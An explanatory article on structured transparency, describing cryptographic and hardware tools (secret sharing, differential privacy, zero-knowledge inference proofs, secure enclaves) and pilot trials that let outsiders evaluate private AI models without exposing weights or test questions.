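# Structured transparency: checking AI systems without full disclosure

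## The problem of sharing information without losing control of it

Structured transparency is a framework that lets one party learn an agreed fact from another party's private information without seeing the information itself. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the framework for sensitive data of all kinds, from hospital records to electricity readings. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it to AI, where a few companies hold valuable models and outsiders want to check what those models can do.

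Outside evaluators usually test a developer's AI model by sending questions through the developer's API, an interface that lets programs send text to the model and get its replies. The questions therefore land on the developer's computers, and if they end up in a later model's training data, that model's score on the test means little. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The evaluator could then test in private, but the developer may lose control of the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described this choice when Google announced a trial meant to avoid it.

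Losing a model's weights is serious because little else prevents its misuse. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes the weights as the parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can train them to stop refusing. Sella Nevo, who studies the theft of AI models, concluded in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that "almost nothing" then prevents abuse.

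The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on abstract puzzles, illustrates the evaluator's side of the risk. Its second benchmark has 120 private tasks and another 120 that it calls "semi-private" because, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they have already been sent to commercial APIs and some may have leaked. The foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* lists its defences. Providers must agree to retain no data, and the foundation releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap can be a sign of leakage. This comparison is the only check among the defences, and it can detect a leak only after it has happened. The foundation cannot verify that providers keep their agreement to retain no data.

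In 2026 even the promise became hard to get. Anthropic announced in June that it could require all traffic on its new models to be retained for 30 days, to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on one of them, Claude Fable 5, rather than expose its questions, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic later introduced a scheme that gives customers the same privacy as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Both sides had a decent reason for what they wanted, as is typical of this problem.

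OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the Google trial, claims in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that every earlier AI evaluation left one side carrying the risk. This is too sweeping, since anyone can download a model with published weights and test it on their own hardware. The claim does hold for models whose developers keep the weights private, including the strongest ones.

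### The general form

The 2020 paper treats cases like this as instances of a much older problem, in which people need others to use their information for one purpose but fear it will be used for another. Its abstract uses "structured transparency" to mean the goal of allowing the productive use without the misuse. Real arrangements only partly reach that goal, so it helps to think of structured transparency as the degree to which a system enforces agreed rules on who may learn what, when, and for what use.

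Some old arrangements do this well without any computing. In a secret ballot, the whole country learns the totals without anyone learning how a neighbour voted. The other standard example is the bomb-sniffing dog, which Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the paper, had worked through two years earlier in *The Future of Surveillance*. A police officer with no tools can either open a bag and see everything in it or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a dog, the officer learns only whether the bag holds a bomb, and opens it only if the dog barks. The bag's owner can see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked, so the officer cannot easily lie about the result. All this supposes an accurate dog, because every false alarm exposes the contents of a harmless bag.

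Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), techniques for computing on or sharing information while limiting what each party learns, now let software do what the dog does in many more situations. Garfinkel's example is a robber who has held up three banks. Police used to collect tens of thousands of people's records from the phone masts near all three banks and look for a number that appeared each time. With a cryptographic protocol from 2014, they receive only the matches, one or two names, and never hold the other records.

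### Four problems

The framework gives four reasons why it is so hard to share one fact and nothing more. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) states all four compactly.

The copy problem is the most basic. Once someone has shared information, they have no technical means of controlling what the recipient does with it. A shop that gives the police its surveillance video to identify a thief also gives them a record of everyone else who came in that day, which they can keep, pass on or search again next year for another reason. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* acknowledges that non-disclosure agreements reduce the risk somewhat. But a contract gives the sender a claim only after the damage is done, and only if the sender finds out. Bluemke and colleagues make the same point about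 licences on openly released AI models, where the developer may have the right to sue over a forbidden use but never learn of it.

Another problem is bundling: one fact often cannot be shared, or cannot be trusted, without others attached to it. A barman needs to know that a customer is old enough to drink, but the driving licence that proves it also shows a name, an address and a height. Simply deleting the surplus information doesn't help, because some of it is needed for proof. If the customer cut out the date of birth and showed only that, it would prove nothing without the photograph that ties the date to the customer.

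The edit problem is that a recipient cannot tell whether the holder of some information changed it before sending it. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of an AI model that changes after passing an audit. A hospital that buys access to the model has the audit report but cannot tell whether the report describes the model it is using. This was still a concern in 2026, when participants in a workshop on verifying AI systems gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* judges this feasible with current methods.

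A trusted third party can deal with all of these problems. Suppose the shop sends its video to an independent examiner, who looks for the thief and gives the police one name. The police have no footage to copy, and they receive only one item from the bundle the examiner saw. The examiner can also check the shop's own recorder to make sure nobody has doctored the film. Auditors, notaries and weapons inspectors all do some version of this job, and societies rely on them constantly.

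The drawback is that the examiner now knows more than anyone else in the arrangement, which creates the recursive oversight problem. An overseer who sees everything could misuse everything, so somebody must oversee the overseer, and that person needs to see just as much to do the job. Adding another layer moves the problem up a level and adds one more person who has seen the private information. The problem is even worse than usual in AI testing, because an independent laboratory that received both the model's weights and the test questions would hold both sides' secrets in one place, giving thieves a single target.

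A sniffer dog avoids the regress of overseers who need overseers of their own, because it cannot tell anyone what else is in the bag. Much of the technical work behind structured transparency amounts to building overseers that can answer the agreed question but cannot reveal anything else.

### Three kinds of flow

The paper analyzes information flows. An information flow is the path information takes from those who hold it, through any computation, to those who receive a result. The paper distinguishes three kinds of flow.

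In a messaging flow, such as a letter, information is meant to reach the recipient unchanged. In a service provider flow, a provider uses the information to compute a result, as when a mapping company takes a person's location and returns directions. In an aggregation flow, such as a census or an election, many people contribute information and the result describes them as a group.

A postman can deliver a sealed envelope without seeing what is inside, but a mapping company has traditionally needed a user's location to work out a route, and a statistics office has needed the individual forms to add them up. Service providers and aggregators therefore became trusted third parties, whether or not anyone had chosen them for that role, which raised the recursive oversight problem. PETs matter most here because they let a party run a computation on data it cannot read.

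Testing an AI model through an API fits the service provider pattern. The evaluator sends questions and receives answers, as a driver sends a location and receives a route. But the provider's model is also secret, and the evaluator would like some assurance about it, for instance that it is the model on sale to the public. Bluemke and colleagues say that API access solves the copy and bundling problems. It largely does for the model's owner, but it creates a new copy problem for the evaluator, because the provider can keep and reuse the test questions.

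### Which flows are right

Trask and colleagues distinguish deciding which information flows are right from enforcing them, and their framework deals only with enforcement. They acknowledge that a company could train an algorithm on its users' online activity in perfectly encrypted form, with mathematical limits on what anyone could learn about an individual. The company could then use the insights to manipulate those same users without breaking any of the technical guarantees. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and say that one must always ask for whom a flow is ideal, since the people with the power to design a system may want something quite different from the people who use it.

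The framework's thinking about ends draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who commented on the 2020 paper. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that privacy depends on whether information moves in keeping with the norms of the setting it came from, rather than on secrecy itself. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has no complaint if the doctor consults a specialist, but has a strong one if the doctor tells the patient's employer. Structured transparency adopts this focus on how information flows, whereas an older debate was about whether data was public or private.

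The theory describes any flow of information by the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the norms that govern its transfer. New technologies have no settled norms, so the theory prescribes two steps for judging them. The first is to find a familiar setting that resembles the new one. For internet search, scholars chose the public library. A library that passed on its readers' borrowing histories would break the norms of libraries, so a search engine that shares search histories is suspect. The second is to ask whether the suspect flow nevertheless serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral and political values. If sharing search histories helped people with their research, it might be acceptable.

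Both steps leave a lot of room for argument, and the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis thinks this is dangerous. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), he found 151 legal sources since 2019 that mentioned the theory, only ten of which discussed it critically and preferred another framework. If courts adopted it, someone would have to pick the analogy and weigh the values, and a large company with good lawyers that appears in such cases repeatedly would usually do better at this than an aggrieved individual. He expects that neutral judges applying the theory in good faith would gradually protect less privacy. He doesn't claim that any rival theory would do better.

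His objection is to contextual integrity as a rule for courts, but it also matters for the enforcement tools. If the stronger party tends to win the argument over which flow is appropriate, better tools will enforce that party's choice. Nissenbaum's theory also leaves a gap when applied to AI testing, because it concerns information about people and draws on norms that developed over generations in clinics, schools and marriages. A file of model weights isn't about anyone, and developers and evaluators have had only a few years to form expectations of each other.

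### Where the framework came from

The name "structured transparency" came from Eric Drexler, who is better known for his early work on nanotechnology. He was using it by 2018, when he mentioned the idea briefly in a talk in London. Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* connected it with the security dilemma, in which two states each arm for defence, each looks aggressive to the other, and an arms race follows. States might avoid this if they could show one another that their weapons were defensive. Garfinkel's talk of the same year also ended with arms agreements, whose inspectors may learn more about a weapon than its owner can accept.

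In his own later account, *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to a sort of structured transparency. They accepted surveillance flights, with limits on how often the aircraft flew and what cameras they carried, and left missile silos visible to satellites so that each side could confirm the other's compliance.

The 2020 paper came out of more than two years of research and conversation around the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford and OpenMined, which had been writing privacy software since 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, gave guidance. Despite these origins, the paper is about data in general, and none of its worked cases is an audit of an AI model for safety. In the first, a researcher asks a hospital for the mean weight of newborns in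 a city, or tests a neural network on its patients' scans, while the hospital keeps the only copy of the records. The second concerns smart electricity meters, whose readings could help save energy but are detailed enough to show which television channel a household is watching. The third, on credit scoring, is the closest to AI governance, because outside auditors would check a bank's algorithm for fairness while the algorithm stayed secret.

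*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* exists in two versions, whose abstracts differ on how far the problems can be solved. The December 2020 abstract, which is still on GovAI's page for the paper, begins with the supposed choice between using data and protecting privacy. It names three problems (copying, bundling and recursive oversight) and says that these barriers "are less fundamental than they often appear". The March 2024 abstract begins with the copy problem, traces many of the other worries back to it, and calls it "not solvable". It says that bundling, editing and oversight make the copy problem worse, and that various fields have partly dealt with them. The edit problem is new to the abstract, though Bluemke and colleagues had already described it in 2023, citing a fuller account as forthcoming. The newer abstract calls the oversight problem "recursive enforcement",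 as does OpenMined's teaching material.

The list of authors also grew from five to nine. The new authors were Drexler, Teddy Collins, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac, whose help was acknowledged in the first version. Isaac is also the first author of Google's 2026 announcement.

Both versions keep the same five parts: privacy and verification for a computation's inputs, the same two for its outputs, and a rule about who may change the arrangement. The later abstract is more careful about what these parts can achieve. They can remove the need to hand over a copy of the data, because the computation runs where the data is held and only an answer comes back. They give no control over a copy that someone already has, and whoever receives the answer can keep it and pass it on.

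## The five parts of the framework and the tools for each

Suppose three AI companies each keep a private count of the incidents their models caused last quarter, such as a leak of customer data or a deleted database. The counts are 12, 7 and 30. The companies are willing to publish the total, but none wants its rivals to see its count. They could give the counts to an auditor, who would then know all three. The framework's five parts describe what the companies need if they don't use an auditor.

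### Input privacy

Input privacy means that a party can process information without seeing it. Trask and colleagues list ten overlapping techniques that provide it. One that suits this case is additive secret sharing. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* explains it with an example in which the number 5 is split into −1 and 6, and each of two friends gets one piece.

Each company splits its count into three shares that add up to the count modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of the sum. It draws two shares at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the third to make the sum correct. It then keeps one share and sends one to each of the other companies.

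| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's count | 45 | 80 | 87 | 12 |
| Company B's count | 31 | 22 | 54 | 7 |
| Company C's count | 60 | 15 | 55 | 30 |
| Column sum | 36 | 17 | 96 | 49 |

Company A adds the three shares it holds, gets 136 and announces 36. The others announce 17 and 96. The announcements add up to 149, so the total is 49. A has received only the number 31 from B, and that number was equally likely whatever B's count was. Even two of B's three shares would fit every count from 0 to 99 equally well. The modulus must be larger than any total that could occur, because 149 real incidents would also have come out as 49.

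Addition is easy because each company can do its part alone. Multiplying two shared numbers is harder because the companies must exchange messages to compute the terms that combine one company's share with another's. Secure multi-party computation is the general name for protocols that let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. AI models multiply numbers billions of times, so running one this way takes a lot of communication.

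Homomorphic encryption provides input privacy differently, by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. The companies could send encrypted counts to a cloud provider, which would add them without being able to read them. But anyone with the key to decrypt the total could also decrypt any individual count they obtained, so the companies would have to split the key between them.

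### Output privacy

Output privacy means that the recipient of a result cannot use it to work out the inputs. The companies' total does not provide this, because A and B can pool their counts, subtract 12 and 7 from 49, and learn that C had 30 incidents. Better encryption cannot prevent this, because A and B need only their own counts and the total that all three companies agreed to publish.

The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result and limits how much any one record can affect it. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

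Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε (epsilon) means the results look nearly the same with or without the record. At ε = 0.5, including the record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely.

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues showed in 2006 how much noise a numerical answer needs. One first works out the answer's sensitivity, the most that changing one record could change it. One then draws noise from the Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero that falls away exponentially on both sides, with a scale of

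b = sensitivity / ε.

Changing one record shifts this curve by at most the sensitivity. A shift of that size changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. About 95% of draws fall within three times the scale.

For the three companies, the amount of noise needed depends on what counts as a record. If they want to hide whether one particular incident happened, the sensitivity is 1, so at ε = 0.5 the noise scale is 2. The published figure will usually be within 6 of the true total, which is close enough to be useful. But C wants to hide its whole count. If the companies cap each count at 50 (and use a modulus above 150), one company can change the total by up to 50, so the scale becomes 100. The published figure could then easily be −80 or 210, and readers would learn almost nothing from it about a true total of 49.

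With 3,000 companies and the same average count, the total would be 49,000, and the same noise would hardly affect it. Differential privacy therefore protects individuals in large groups much better than those in small ones. This is awkward for AI governance because only a few companies build the strongest models.

Repeated releases also weaken the protection, because their epsilons add up. Four quarterly totals at 0.5 each, for a combined epsilon of 2, allow a factor of e², or about 7.4. OpenMined describes giving each researcher a "privacy budget" of epsilon and warns that ten researchers with budgets of 20 could pool their results and reach 200. Even a budget of 20 is very loose, since e²⁰ is about 485 million.

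### Input verification

Input verification lets a recipient check where the inputs came from and whether they have the claimed properties. Secret sharing does not provide this check. If A enters 2 instead of 12, the protocol still runs normally and gives a total of 39.

A digital signature shows which company signed a number and whether the number has changed since. The company can then be held responsible for it, but the signature does not show that the number is accurate.

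A commitment also prevents the company from later claiming a different count. The company combines its count with a long random number, runs both through a hash function (which turns any data into a short fingerprint) and publishes the fingerprint. It could not find another count that gives the same fingerprint. Without the random number, a rival could compute the fingerprint of every plausible count, say 0 to 50, and see which one matched.

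To catch a false count, the companies need evidence from when the incidents happened. Each company could record its incidents in a signed log, where every entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one. If an outsider regularly saves the newest fingerprint, the company cannot delete an old entry without creating a mismatch with the saved fingerprints. The company could then prove that the count it shared equals the number of entries, without showing the entries.

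An incident that never entered the log would still be missing. Trask and colleagues mention voting systems in which each voter can check that the final tally includes their vote. Customers who report incidents could similarly check that their reports were included if they got a receipt for each one. For incidents that only the company's staff saw, somebody would still have to inspect the company or protect its whistleblowers.

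### Output verification

Output verification lets a recipient check that the agreed computation was carried out. Company B could share its count honestly but announce a column sum of 7 instead of 17, which would again make the total 39. One safeguard is a type of commitment that can be added to others without being opened. If every company commits to its shares, anyone can combine the commitments to the three shares B holds and check B's announcement against the result, without learning any of the shares.

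Zero-knowledge proofs do this for much more complicated computations. They let a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. For an AI model, the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that the committed weights produced a particular reply to a particular prompt.

To build the proof, the provider writes the whole computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value. The equations are then converted into polynomials, which the checker tests at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the tests will almost certainly detect a false step anywhere in the computation. In practice, the points come from a hash of the commitments, so the provider can produce the proof alone without being able to choose the points.

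The proof hides the weights, but it does not show that the model is safe or that its answer is correct. It is useful to an evaluator when it refers to the same commitment as the test, because customers can then confirm that they are using the model the evaluator examined. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) applies such proofs to evaluations, so that a developer can prove a model's score on a performance or fairness test while keeping the weights private.

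### Flow governance

Flow governance determines who can approve or change an information flow. The three companies agreed to one total per quarter. If two of them could decide to rerun the calculation without C, they could subtract the new total from the old one and learn C's count.

With additive secret sharing, nobody can reconstruct the total without all three column sums, so any company that expects an embarrassing total can block it by withholding its sum. Threshold sharing lets a smaller group recover the secret. For example, to share the number 12 so that any two of three people can recover it, we can use a straight line that has height 12 at 0 and a random slope, say 5. The shares are the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27. Any two shares determine the line, including its height at 0. A single share is consistent with every possible height at 0, provided the arithmetic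 is done modulo a prime such as 101.

The same method can split the key that opens an encrypted total. If any two of the three companies could use the key, no single company could block the result, but two could conspire to open the third's count. Outside key-holders help with both problems. If a regulator and a university also hold shares and any four of the five holders must agree, no single holder can block the total, and the three companies cannot open anything by themselves.

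Bluemke and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for research on especially sensitive AI models, with funders or groups that defend vulnerable people among those who must approve. Key-holders still need to understand what they are approving, because a program labelled "quarterly total" could instead print each company's count.

### Cost and trust

No single tool provides all five parts. The tools also differ in what they cost and in what their users must trust.

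| Tool | Main cost | What its users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Heavy computation, even for simple tasks | The encryption and whoever holds the key |
| Multi-party computation | Many messages between the parties | That too many parties will not conspire |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Heavy computation for the prover, much less for the checker | The mathematics and the software |
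| Secure enclaves | Little extra computation | The chip maker and the hardware |

Homomorphic encryption alone does not show that the cloud provider ran the right program, and a zero-knowledge proof alone does not hide a customer's prompt from the provider. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy‑enhancing technologies* notes that combining tools can make up for their individual limits, though keeping the combination efficient and usable is hard. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation both add significant overhead when used to run language models.

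A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. It runs a large model privately with the least overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that this shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys, the firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from its behaviour.

### The price of proving a language model's reply

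*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, gives a commercial reason for wanting such proofs: a provider may secretly run a smaller model to save money. Until recently, the proofs took far too long for this use. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove one token (a word or part of one) from LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the same model in tests for *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). On ordinary processors, proofs were slow even for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for 16 tokens took 104 seconds with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds with the large one.

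In November 2026, two systems scaled to models of a commercially useful size. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented the other. The FlashProve figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and from Solberg's comparison of the two systems.

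| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, about 44 a second |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
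| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |

The only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). Progress has been very fast, but a provider that proved every reply would still need dozens of times as much hardware. Proving only a sample of replies, or an evaluation, is more affordable. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

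The last two rows of the comparison matter as much as speed. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the numbers inside the computation, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve protects secret weights but checks less. By default, it confirms only the most likely next token after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but it still accepts a reply that the provider cut short.

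FlashProve's secrecy also depends on software that is hard to check. Its developers wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound and hides the weights, but Pogorelec reports that they do not guarantee the running code matches the protocol exactly. An error in the checking program could let a false proof through, and an error in the proving program, which the team has not formally verified, could leak the weights.

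Song raises a more basic objection. Commercial models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how the provider groups requests. Both new systems instead generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which can choose different words. FlashProve's whole-number model disagreed with the original about the most likely next token at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text, and Sable's disagreed at 13.7%. An honest provider that serves the ordinary model may therefore be unable to prove some of its replies.

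Solberg's answer is to serve the whole-number model to customers. It runs as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, and at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32 at once. Its accuracy on two standard tests, measured with two newer Qwen models, was within 1.7 points of the original's. This seems an acceptable tradeoff for an audit, but a company would have to change its product.

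Song would leave the product unchanged and check random samples of the original computation, allowing for rounding. Because of that allowance, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass at the default settings. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters already took 450 seconds of GPU time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* cuts proof time to milliseconds by committing to the computation and opening a few random paths through it, but each opening reveals some of the weights to the checker.

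### Two cases from the 2020 paper

Not every flow needs all five parts. Trask and colleagues think smart electricity meters need only three. Input privacy would let a power company compute statistics or train a model without seeing a household's readings. Output privacy would stop anyone from inferring one household's readings from the results, and the noise added to do this would do little harm to the statistics because they cover so many households. Flow governance would give a say to groups unlikely to side with the company against its customers, such as privacy campaigners.

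The example leaves out both kinds of verification on the assumption that nobody has a reason to falsify the data or the computation. That is plausible for research into saving energy, but it would stop being true if the same readings were used to calculate people's bills, because a household could then save money by reporting less energy than it used.

Credit scoring needs a different combination. Input privacy would let a bank compute scores without collecting everyone's personal records in one place. Applicants could supply signed records directly, and tampering would invalidate the signature. The outside fairness audit depends on output verification, and the bank would also have to prove that it uses the audited algorithm on real applicants.

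## Trials on real AI systems

PySyft is OpenMined's open-source Python library. It lets an outsider submit a program to the owner of private information. If the owner approves, the program runs and the outsider receives only the result. Since 2023, OpenMined and its partners have tried this on a video site's recommendation algorithm, a public language model used in place of a secret one, and one of Google's models.

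### A video site's recommendations

In March 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Governments and technology companies then formed the Christchurch Call, which aims to remove such content and find out whether recommendation algorithms lead people to it. Outsiders could not easily study the algorithms' role because the necessary data would expose both the users and the algorithms. In a trial that ended in November 2023, four outside researchers sent questions to LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video platform, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website.

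*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how researchers studied Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm. The company put a table on a secure server that listed each video's title, tags and how strongly the algorithm recommended it. It also gave the researchers a mock table, so they could write and debug a program without seeing the real data. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm favoured suggestive videos, and submitted their program with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the program run on the real table.

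The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of videos received 75% of the recommendations, a less even spread than LinkedIn's. Differential privacy protected individual users in the results, and each company set its own privacy budget. Since the researchers never held the data, they avoided most of the usual legal work.

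This protection covered only the companies' secrets. Dailymotion could read the researchers' program and could have refused to run it, but the researchers could not check that the table was complete or that their program had run on it. Beers and Toner mention that an owner could cheat by deleting logs, and leave the remedy to future versions of the software. The risk of cheating hardly matters when a company has volunteered, but it would matter a great deal in an audit the company expected to fail. The researchers' question was also fairly safe, and not closely related to the terrorist content that the Christchurch Call exists to fight.

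### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave can protect an evaluator's questions as well as a developer's model. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains that an enclave, unlike homomorphic encryption, decrypts data inside a protected part of the processor and memory and works on it in readable form. This makes enclaves fast, but it also lets the software inside read everything. Each side therefore needs to know exactly which software is inside before sending in a secret.

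Attestation provides this knowledge. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the joint report on the Google trial, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
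2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer takes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application.
4. The user sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the fingerprints and a public key that the enclave has just created.
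5. The user checks the signature, checks the random number (which rules out an old report), and compares the fingerprints with those of the software they expect.
6. If everything matches, the user sends the data through a channel tied to the public key in the report, so that no other machine can receive it.

A fingerprint alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. To find out which program, people must be able to build the software from public source code and get an identical file every time. Anyone can then work out the correct fingerprint, and a single honest person who gets a different one can expose a substitution. The lowest layers are an exception, because Intel and AMD keep some of the code in their chips closed and users have to trust the companies about that code.

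Attestation also doesn't cover data that nobody fingerprinted. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits advised developers to fingerprint all critical data and never to trust the rest.

When two parties share an enclave, both go through these checks before sending anything. One of them has to start the enclave and pay for it, but the only extra power this gives that party is to switch it off.

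### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined tried this arrangement in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. Anthropic acted as the owner of a secret model and the institute as the owner of a secret test, but the trial used public stand-ins for both. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the test was five rows of CAMEL Biology, a collection of biology questions and answers.

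Each organisation kept its asset on its own server, next to a mock version. A researcher wrote the evaluation program using the mocks, and both organisations read and signed it. The enclave then received the real model and questions through encrypted channels, ran the program, sent the researcher the results and shut down.

Published accounts differ on how long this took. Beers and Toner write that the evaluation ran in under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave, which is true but very loose. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, who ran the trial, reports that writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds in all, with everyone on one call. That total includes 1 minute and 11 seconds for moving the assets into the enclave, running the program and returning the results.

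The 28 minutes do not include the time spent setting up servers and firewalls or getting any permission the staff needed from their own organisations. The team had listed approval time among the things it wanted to assess, but published no figure for it. For a company deciding whether to take part, getting approval could easily take the most time.

In the trial, Anthropic could read the evaluation code and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, both of which a real evaluation would have to hide. Nobody had yet put a secret model into such a system. The team that ran the trial also listed an unsolved research problem. When many processors work together, the timing of their messages could reveal something about the model. Beers and Toner were therefore premature in concluding that the foundational research was done, that larger models would need only engineering, and that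 AI companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Two evaluators tested a secret model in the trial that Google announced in August 2026. One was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched that January. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve, and no model had processed the ones AVERI used before. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

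The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The arrangement was meant to keep its weights from the evaluators and the prompts and replies from Google. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff grade them. It then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, according to the newsletter MINT's summary of AVERI's pilot report by Carly Tryens. Nobody published a safety score. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work.

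| | 2024 trial | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, secret |
| Test | Five public questions | Unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's private prompts |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Graphics processor | NVIDIA H100 | One NVIDIA H100 |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA services | Google services |
| Code hidden from the other side | None | Part of Google's |

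Google and its partners call the model "frontier-class", which somewhat overstates its capability. Google had made it generally available in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest member of the Gemini 2.5 family. It fitted on one graphics processor, while the largest models need many, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this multi-processor setup as the next milestone.

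They also put the computing overhead below 5%, citing NVIDIA's own 2023 tests of the H100. The account of the 2024 trial also relied on a published figure, so neither trial measured the overhead, though the figure of below 5% may well be right. The authors think the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since agreed to do joint research with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

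### Approving code that is partly hidden

In the GPT-2 trial, both sides could read all the code. This would not work for Gemini, because the code that runs a commercial model contains trade secrets. Evaluators may also want to hide how they analyse the replies. But if one side hides its code, that code could copy the other side's secrets and send them out of the enclave.

The solution in *Double Blind Evals* relies on the fact that even secret programs consist of ordinary parts. The code for a language model mostly adds, multiplies and rearranges tables of numbers, using functions from public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The trade secret is how the developer combines these functions. A function such as addition reveals nothing about Gemini and cannot open a network connection.

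The developer can black out the sensitive lines and submit the rest. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere. The evaluator can then approve the program based on the visible code and the result of this check. An evaluator can use the same method to hide parts of its own code from the developer.

Even with the list, hidden code could disguise a secret as part of the agreed output, for example in the choice of words in a reply. Who receives the output therefore matters, and in AVERI's test only AVERI could decrypt it.

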